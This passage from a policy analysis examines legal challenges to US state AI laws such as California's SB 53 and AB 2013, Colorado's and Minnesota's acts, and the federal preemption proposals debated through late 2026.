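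The company's best argument would be that it can't separate its customers by state. The pork producers argued similarly that, because butchers sell cuts from one pig in many states, a farmer must raise the whole animal to California's standard. This argument persuaded the dissenters, and it fits a general-purpose model even better because the developer trains it once for everyone. The "California effect" depends on this indivisibility, so the rules most likely to spread are also those most open to a challenge under *Pike*. A court would still have to weigh the burden on interstate commerce against the benefit of preventing mass deaths, which is presumably greater than the benefit of better conditions for pigs but much harder to estimate.

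A rule about a model that nobody in California can use would be harder to defend. *Ross* left intact an older objection to laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer has no geographical limit, so read literally it covers a Texas company with no staff or users in California. A court would probably interpret the definition to require some connection with California, which every leading developer has.

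### Compelled facts and compelled opinions

The First Amendment limits a state's power to make a company speak as well as its power to silence one. Courts apply roughly three levels of scrutiny, and LawAI notes that the level a court applies to a transparency law can decide the case.

| Test | Speech it covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Uncontroversial facts about a company's own goods or services | The duty is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome |
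| *Central Hudson* (1980) | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Opinions, and speech outside commerce | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

xAI's suit against AB 2013, California's act on training data, is the main AI case on these tests. The company claims that the act compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague to follow. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the act while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the reasoning. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. A buyer might want to know, for instance, whether a model had trained on medical data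 before relying on its medical answers.

Bernal applied *Central Hudson*, although he was inclined to think the act also met the easier *Zauderer* standard. He found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood, and said that evidence might still show that the summaries are of little use to consumers. The state's case is weak on this point because OpenAI and Anthropic named no datasets in their summaries. The vaguer the summaries are, the harder it is to argue that requiring them directly advances any state interest.

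The vagueness claim did worse. xAI argued that the act does not define "dataset", but Bernal observed that the company used the word with ease throughout its own complaint. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the trade-secret claim did not win an injunction either.

xAI argued its appeal before the Ninth Circuit on 18 November, and the court had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undo other disclosure laws as well. The title probably overstates the danger, because the court could rule on training data alone and a decision at this stage would not end the case.

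### What a climate case means for AI reports

Nine days before that hearing, the Ninth Circuit decided a very similar dispute over two California climate laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains how the judges distinguished between the duties the laws impose.

Companies must report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The judges treated these reports as commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson*, and let the state enforce the requirement. They applied strict scrutiny to a second requirement, to report emissions by suppliers and customers, because it concerned other people's conduct, and found it likely unconstitutional. They reached the same conclusion about a law requiring companies to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks, because companies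 would have to predict future laws and lawsuits and make value judgments on a politically contested subject.

The ruling is preliminary. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) notes that the trial court has not decided the merits and that either side may ask the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal. For now, the ruling binds the judges hearing xAI's case.

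AB 2013 looks fairly safe under this reasoning, because most of its 12 questions concern what the developer did, such as what data it collected, when, and whether it paid. The questions about who owns the data and whether copyright protects it are closer to the second climate duty, since the answers may depend on other people's rights.

SB 53 is more exposed to a First Amendment challenge. When developers release a model, they must publish not only plain facts, such as its release date and supported languages, but also summaries of their predictions about whether it could contribute to 50 deaths. Developers must also send Cal OES summaries of the risks from internal use, and keeping these confidential may not protect that requirement. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit objected to another California law that made online businesses write reports on how their services might harm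 children, even though those reports would go only to the attorney general, on request.

The state would have good answers. Preventing mass deaths is a more compelling aim than informing investors. SB 53 also lets each company choose its own thresholds and methods, while the judges in the climate case objected to requiring companies to express opinions within a framework the state prescribed. A developer that already publishes risk assessments voluntarily would struggle to show that being required to do so harms it. That may be why xAI chose to challenge training-data disclosure, which could help copyright holders sue.

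The judges in the climate case also suggested that California could regulate emissions directly instead of requiring companies to write about them. The same reasoning would favour requiring AI developers to run a safety test over requiring them to publish an opinion about safety. The legislature chose disclosure partly because it seemed less burdensome, but disclosure may be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

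### Colorado's act and equal protection

xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over SB 24-205, the act that required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

The Justice Department relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. It argued that a company can avoid unintended racial disparities only by taking race into account, so the act in effect required discrimination. It also objected that the act exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

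Federal employment law has also prohibited unjustified disparities since the 1970s, and Congress wrote that rule into statute in 1991. A court that accepted the first part of the theory would cast doubt on the federal rule and on Illinois's HB 3773, which forbids employers to use AI with discriminatory effects. Local Law 144 would be safer because it requires employers to measure disparities but not to remove them. The objection to the diversity exemption is narrower, and a legislature could resolve it by deleting a sentence.

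No judge decided any of these questions. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) shows that the court's order followed a joint request from xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general. The order protected companies from penalties until 14 days after a ruling on an injunction that xAI had not yet requested. Jung nonetheless counts the case as the Task Force's first win and writes that the court "fully blocked enforcement". Colorado repealed the act in May, which removed the duty of care that the department had attacked. The suit may have helped persuade legislators to act quickly, but it set no precedent for other states.

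### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

Minnesota's law applies directly to what an AI product does. Since 1 August 2026, it has prohibited software developers, website operators and others from letting users alter a photo of an identifiable person to realistically depict intimate parts that the original did not show. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* gives the penalty as $500,000 per violation. If each image counted as a separate violation, a thousand images could cost a developer $500 million.

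xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricts speech because of its content and covers too much lawful expression. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to content-based restrictions. In August the Justice Department filed in support of xAI, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported. Judge Donovan Frank refused an injunction on 4 September, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether the law was constitutional.

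On 2 October the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order does not settle the main questions, including whether an image that software generates at a user's request is the developer's speech, the user's, or neither. xAI says that its image generator already has "rigorous protections" against such pictures. If so, the ban requires little beyond what the company says it already does, although the penalties would make every failure of those protections expensive.

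The Justice Department supported suits that xAI had started in Colorado and Minnesota. Jung expects the department to have more difficulty with cases it brings alone.

### Disclosure duties, audit duties and bans

The ratings below are estimates based on these cases, and a Ninth Circuit ruling on AB 2013 could change the first two.

| Duty | Example | Main legal weakness | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
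| Publish facts about one's own conduct | AB 2013 | *Central Hudson*, if the facts are of little use to customers | Low to moderate |
| Publish judgments about future risk | Risk summaries under SB 53 | Strict scrutiny | Moderate to high |
| Undergo an audit | Local Law 144; Illinois SB 315 | Compelled publication of the results; cost to out-of-state firms | Low to moderate |
| Stop a product from producing certain content | Minnesota's nudification ban | Strict scrutiny of content-based rules | High |

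An audit duty regulates both conduct and speech. Illinois can probably require a developer to hire an auditor and open its files, much as states require inspections in other industries. The developer's First Amendment objection would concern the duty to publish the report. Because the report covers whether the company followed its own framework, which is a question about past conduct, it should receive the more lenient review that the judges in the climate case applied to disclosure of a company's own emissions. Local Law 144's impact ratios are also facts about past decisions. If a court did strike down Illinois's publication duty, the state could still require the audits, but the public would not see the results.

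Whether a ban is likely to survive a legal challenge depends on what it prohibits. A state that forbids employers to reject applicants by software alone is regulating conduct, so an employer has little basis for a First Amendment challenge. A ban on advice or images is open to the free-speech claim that xAI made in Minnesota and RealPage made against rent-software laws. A ban on training a dangerous model would be easier to defend as a rule about conduct, but a developer in another state would challenge it under *Pike*. Minnesota's ban is the only law in the table that directly requires a change to a product (the third step on the four-step scale). It is also the only one that an appeals court has suspended.

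## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress can override a state AI law even if the law would survive a challenge in court. It has considered several proposals to do so since mid-2025 and passed none, so states can still enforce their AI laws unless a judge has stopped them. The first proposal would have suspended almost all state AI laws for ten years without replacing them. Most of the later ones would also impose federal duties on developers.

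| Date | Measure | State laws it would override | What it would put in place | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium | Almost all laws specific to AI, for ten years | Essentially nothing | Senate removed it, 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | None directly | Lawsuits against state laws, threats to federal funding, a request for legislation | In effect |
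| March 2026 | White House framework | Rules on AI development, and others that impose "undue burdens" | National rules for Congress to write | Not enacted |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Laws "specifically regulating" model development, for three years | Published frameworks, incident reports, licensed outside auditors | Discussion draft |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | State AI laws, on terms still under negotiation | A duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models | Not enacted |
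| October 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill | Some state laws | A power to block a model after showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Anthropic promised to rewrite the clause on state laws |

### From a moratorium to a trade

In the summer of 2025, Republicans put the moratorium into a budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn reached a compromise on it with Senator Ted Cruz, then abandoned the deal less than 24 hours later, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* The Senate vote that followed showed how divided even Republicans were over the idea, according to ML Strategies' *2026 AI Policy and Semiconductor Outlook* (2026).

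That November, Republican lawmakers were looking for another way to pass similar language (Quinlan, 2025). The attempt failed, and in December President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in WLF, 2026).

The order cannot cancel state laws, so it relies on the Justice Department's litigation task force and on the administration's threat to withhold federal funds, such as broadband grants, from states whose AI laws the administration considers too restrictive. It also told two presidential advisers to work with Congress on a law that would override state AI laws. DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026* lists the subjects this law was to leave to the states, including child safety, data centres and state government purchasing.

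The White House published its framework for a federal law to preempt state AI rules on 20 March 2026. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) says the document creates no duties and only tells Congress what the administration wants. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumers and children, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. They would lose the power to regulate AI development, which the White House calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon". Proskauer notes that the administration asked Congress to act by the end of the year.

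### The June draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the draft as a trade. Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, accepted real duties for developers. Trahan, who had wanted more oversight of AI, accepted a broad override of state laws.

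Some of the draft's duties match SB 53 almost word for word, but its enforcement is stronger. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists a maximum fine of $1 million per day, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. A large developer that broke its own framework for 30 days could owe up to $30 million under the draft. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to order the company to stop.

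The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Department of Commerce, would license the private auditors that large developers must hire. It could revoke an auditor's licence for a serious lack of independence. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) puts CAISI's present budget at $15 million a year, and the draft would authorise $100 million. The override of state laws would end after three years, but the summary gives no such limit for the federal duties. Unless Congress acted again, developers could then face both federal and state rules.

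Obernolte followed the draft in July with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Its stated purpose is federal oversight of both the development and deployment of frontier AI, whereas the June draft had left deployment largely to the states.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on its terms. Developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain models, though its decisions could be challenged in federal court. This would go well beyond SB 53, which lets each company decide what is too dangerous to release. As of mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

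Politico published Anthropic's draft on 16 October, after the company circulated it privately in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates found the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, and that Anthropic conceded the draft's clause on state laws was "not precise enough".

### The meaning of "specifically regulating"

The June draft would override any state or local law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Obernolte's summary uses "targeting" instead of "regulating". That suggests a narrower clause, because a law can regulate model development without being aimed at it, but courts would apply the bill's wording.

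The draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Laws on the use or deployment of AI would stay in force, as would laws that apply to everyone, such as those on civil rights and product liability.

Bullock describes two ways a court could read the clause. The court could look only at what a state law names, in which case a law about "operators of chatbots" would survive because it does not mention development. Or it could look at the law's effect and strike it down if a company could realistically comply only by changing how it trains a model. Bullock expects the second reading, because courts have read similar clauses that way. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling certain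 meat because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate, which federal law barred states from doing.

No existing federal statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so any account of which state laws the clause would override is a forecast. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly override Texas's TRAIGA, California's AB 2013 and Colorado's new act, as well as the frontier-model laws. This seems too confident for Colorado's act, because a bank can notify a rejected applicant and offer human review without anyone retraining a model. The act's requirement that makers disclose their training data is more likely to be overridden, since Trahan's office lists AB 2013, which also requires only disclosure, among the laws the draft would override.

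### Three laws under the draft

| Law | What it regulates | Likely result | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | An employer's use of hiring software | Survives | High |
| SB 53 | How developers assess and manage catastrophic risk | Overridden, with similar federal duties in its place | High |
| A law on chatbots for children | What a chatbot may say to a child, and what the company must tell families | Partly survives | Low |

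New York City's Local Law 144 applies when, for example, a Manhattan bank uses a CV screener, well after the underlying model has been deployed. The bank complies by hiring an auditor and posting the results, and nobody has to change the model. Even if the city set a minimum impact ratio of 0.8, the bank could comply by choosing another tool. The proposed 2025 moratorium would very probably have suspended the law, because the law applies specifically to automated tools.

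The draft would preempt SB 53, because its definition of development includes the testing and release decisions that a frontier AI framework describes. Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. State attorneys general could enforce the federal version and opt to receive incident reports and audits.

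The replacement would be weaker than the state laws in a few places. Developers would have 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, as in California, but starting in January, New York and Illinois will allow only 72 hours. The draft protects safety staff who report a violation of federal law, whereas SB 53 also protects those who report a serious danger that breaks no law. Bullock considers this difference a serious defect in the draft, though he adds that Trahan's office has signalled it may fix it. California might still argue that its protection survives as an employment law.

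A state chatbot law is hard to classify under the draft. Such a law might require companies to check users' ages, remind children that they are talking to a machine, and prevent the chatbot from encouraging self-harm. A company can meet the first two requirements with software around the model. To meet the third, it might add a filter that blocks dangerous answers, or it might have to fine-tune the model itself, which the draft counts as development.

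DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concludes that laws on companion chatbots would be unaffected. Bullock is less sure, and cites Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act as a law that addresses operators but may require changes in training. Under his reading, the outcome would depend on engineering evidence. If the state could show that an inexpensive filter stopped nearly all harmful answers, its law would regulate deployment and survive. If filters missed too many, which is when a safer model is most needed, the developer could argue that only retraining would work and that the law was therefore void.

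A sentence expressly protecting child-safety laws could settle whether the bill overrides them. In *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the American Action Forum, a think tank that sees merit in national standards, also identifies the line between development and deployment as an open question.

### Where the patchwork is worst

Supporters of preemption usually argue that companies can't follow 50 different sets of rules. This fairly describes the hiring and automated-decision laws, whose definitions and duties differ from place to place.

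But the June draft would leave most of those laws in force. It would mainly override the frontier-model laws, which share most of their wording and bind perhaps five to ten companies. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) tells clients that many organisations may be overestimating the draft's importance, because its duties fall on frontier developers and most companies only use AI. An employer with branches in four states would have almost as much legal work after the bill passed as before.

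The cost argument is stronger against AB 2013 because the act applies to developers of any size. A start-up with six employees must document its training data just as Google must. Trahan's office gives this as a reason for overriding the act and limiting disclosure to the largest developers. California could solve the problem itself by adding a revenue threshold.

Conflicts in which one state forbids what another requires are hard to find among the laws that bind model developers, but they could arise later. For example, one state might require chatbots to refuse certain political or medical questions while another prohibited such refusals, and a developer with one model for the whole country could not easily satisfy both. Federal preemption aimed at such conflicts would need to cover far less than all model development.

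### What the $600 billion rests on

The largest figure in the debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, which calculated that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. The group attributes the savings to cheaper government purchases and to higher tax revenue from an AI-driven productivity boom (S&P Global, 2025).

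The estimate therefore depends on how much AI will raise productivity, how much state laws would reduce that gain, and how much of the difference would reach the Treasury. It does not measure what companies spend on compliance. The dispute is over how much state laws would reduce the productivity gain, and nobody has yet measured that.

A rough example shows how large the assumed effect must be. Suppose AI adds $1 trillion a year to the economy and the federal government collects 17 percent of that, or $170 billion. If all of the projected savings came from taxes, they would average $60 billion a year, so state laws would have to reduce AI's contribution to the economy by about 35 percent. If AI added $5 trillion, the reduction would be 7 percent. Both percentages would be lower if some of the savings came from government purchases. Even so, laws that mostly require published documents, notices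 and audits seem unlikely to have an effect this large.

Actual compliance costs look far smaller than $60 billion a year. An expensive bias audit under Local Law 144 costs around $30,000, so that sum would pay for two million of them annually. State laws could still do more harm than their direct costs suggest, for instance if fear of lawsuits kept hospitals from adopting useful tools. That possibility would justify studying adoption in states with and without AI laws, but it does not support a specific estimate in the billions.

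### One state setting national policy

One objection to state AI laws is that people in Texas may use models that follow California's rules, even though they do not vote for California's legislators. JD Supra's *2026 AI Policy and Semiconductor Outlook* says many already see California's SB 53 as a de facto national standard. The objection does not depend on any estimate of cost, and it would be strong if California required a particular design for every model.

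SB 53 requires much less than that, mainly documents and reports. The June draft is also an odd remedy for California's influence because Congress would be adopting California's text, though representatives from every state would have voted on it and could change it.

Federal officials also have powers that no state has. According to Bullock, on 12 June the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. No state AI law is known to have taken a leading model off the market. Bullock, who thinks the national security risks require a federal law, calls the decision a rushed use of powers that Congress did not design for AI. A statute could give a company notice, published criteria and a right of appeal.

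He also doubts that Illinois can run a good audit system while developers choose and pay their auditors. CAISI could set standards for audits and refuse licences to firms that approve everything. This is a convincing argument for a federal system but a weaker one for preemption, since Congress could license auditors and still let states keep their own laws. The two are linked for political reasons. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and he may not support the federal duties without it.

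### What states can do that Congress has not

The simplest argument against preemption is that Congress has passed no general AI law. A moratorium would have left developers with less regulation than before, while the June draft would replace some state laws and cancel others. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the draft turns the floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". His group would accept preemption if a strong federal system came first. It would limit preemption to the exact function that Congress takes over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk, and would preserve people's right to sue.

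Supporters of state laws also describe the states as laboratories for policy. K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) describes a familiar pattern in which states act while the federal government debates, and Congress later borrows from their laws. The June draft fits this pattern closely.

State and local AI laws have a mixed record as experiments, though. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks in California, New York and Illinois, and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Congress has little to compare when states copy one another. Illinois's outside audits differ from the other states' rules, but they don't start until 2028, and a three-year override passed now would prevent anyone from learning how they work. The most useful result so far comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 showed that an audit requirement achieves little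 if officials cannot tell who must get an audit.

States have moved faster than Congress, and three adopted frontier-model laws within ten months. Within weeks of the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training. If the June draft had been law, California could not have made that change until the override ended. The Department of Commerce could have written new rules, but Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

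Bullock opposes the draft for this reason, although he considers its federal provisions the best yet proposed. He expects AI's risks to grow and states to pass stricter laws from 2027 to 2029, all of which the override would block. So far, though, strict bills have mostly failed in the states too, so the draft might block fewer laws than he fears.

### Pressure on Tennessee and Missouri

The administration has also tried to stop state laws before they pass. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* describes direct pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, alongside the executive order and the push for federal legislation.

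The clearest case is Tennessee, where Senator Ken Yager, a Republican, presented a bill on large frontier models and companion chatbots to a state Senate committee on 24 March. Two weeks later he supported an amendment that removed the section on frontier models. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* attributes the change to White House intervention. The chatbot provisions stayed, and the executive order had asked Congress not to override child-safety laws.

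In Missouri, opponents of an AI liability bill warned that the state could lose $900 million in federal broadband funding. No AI developer is likely to pay Missouri fines anywhere near that amount, so a legislator could support the bill's aims and still vote against it. Frontier-model bills in Nebraska, Florida and Utah also stalled or changed after federal pressure. Some might have failed anyway, since most state bills do.

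The pressure did not stop New York, which finalised the RAISE Act a week after the White House published its framework, or Illinois, which adopted SB 315 in July. Democrats govern both states and had less reason to fear displeasing the president. Developers would be in almost the same position if Tennessee had passed its bill, because a company that already publishes a framework under California law would have had little more to do to comply with a similar law in Tennessee.

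That makes it unlikely that the administration fought these bills because of their immediate cost to companies. It may have wanted to keep Republican states from endorsing California's approach, because their endorsement would make a national override harder to pass. The pressure strongly suggests that the White House takes state laws seriously, but it is only weak evidence that those laws have changed how anyone builds a model.

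### Reading the lobbying

Companies presumably would not spend money to remove state laws that had no effect. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports lobbying totals for the third quarter of 2025, when California passed SB 53. Meta spent $5.8 million, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000. Meta's total was almost six times the maximum fine under SB 53.

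These totals cover everything the companies lobby about in Washington, including chip export rules, in which Nvidia has a great deal at stake. Election spending shows the companies' aims somewhat better, and developers' money has gone to both sides. According to Transformer, the political fund Leading the Future had raised more than $50 million by early 2026 for candidates the fund describes as "pro-AI". Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of a campaign for AI safety.

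Companies' policy requests are more informative than their spending. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposed a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). A company that found SB 53 burdensome would ask Congress to remove its duties rather than extend them nationwide, so OpenAI can evidently live with them. The proposal would also protect OpenAI from future state laws that might impose a duty of care or let injured people sue.

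Trade groups reason similarly. The Software & Information Industry Association responded to SB 53 by urging Congress to adopt a unified national framework. SB 53 was mild, but the industry had reason to worry about dozens of stricter laws. OpenAI may also want its duties to apply to competitors that do less.

AB 2013 is a partial exception. The June draft would cancel it without creating an equivalent federal duty to describe training data, and xAI has spent a year in court trying to block the law. That effort suggests the disclosure requirement is a real burden to the company, though its main concern may be copyright suits. On the whole, the lobbying suggests that developers fear future state laws much more than they object to existing ones.

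### After the November elections

Before the elections, party leaders disagreed about whether Congress should regulate AI. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for Congress to act immediately (NPR, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). The same day, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance of passing a law before the elections was essentially gone.

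Democrats then won both houses and take control in January 2027. They are divided on the subject. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between members who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping rules. But their leaders had opposed blanket moratoriums, and Law360's *Prepping for White House's Proposed AI Framework* had suggested that Democrats might do better to wait for a majority before negotiating.

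A repeat of the 2025 moratorium now has almost no chance of passing, since Democrats can keep it from reaching a vote. A strict federal law would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto threat as an opening for light regulation. Trump could also threaten to veto any law that doesn't override state AI laws, so the exchange at the centre of the June draft may well return.

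The terms would probably be better for the states. House plans from November would let states keep laws stronger than the federal rule. A federal deadline of 15 days for incident reports would then apply nationwide, but New York could still require them within 72 hours. Companies would get a common minimum but not the single standard that they and the White House have asked for. If the two sides cannot agree, New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 will take effect on 1 January with no federal law to displace them.
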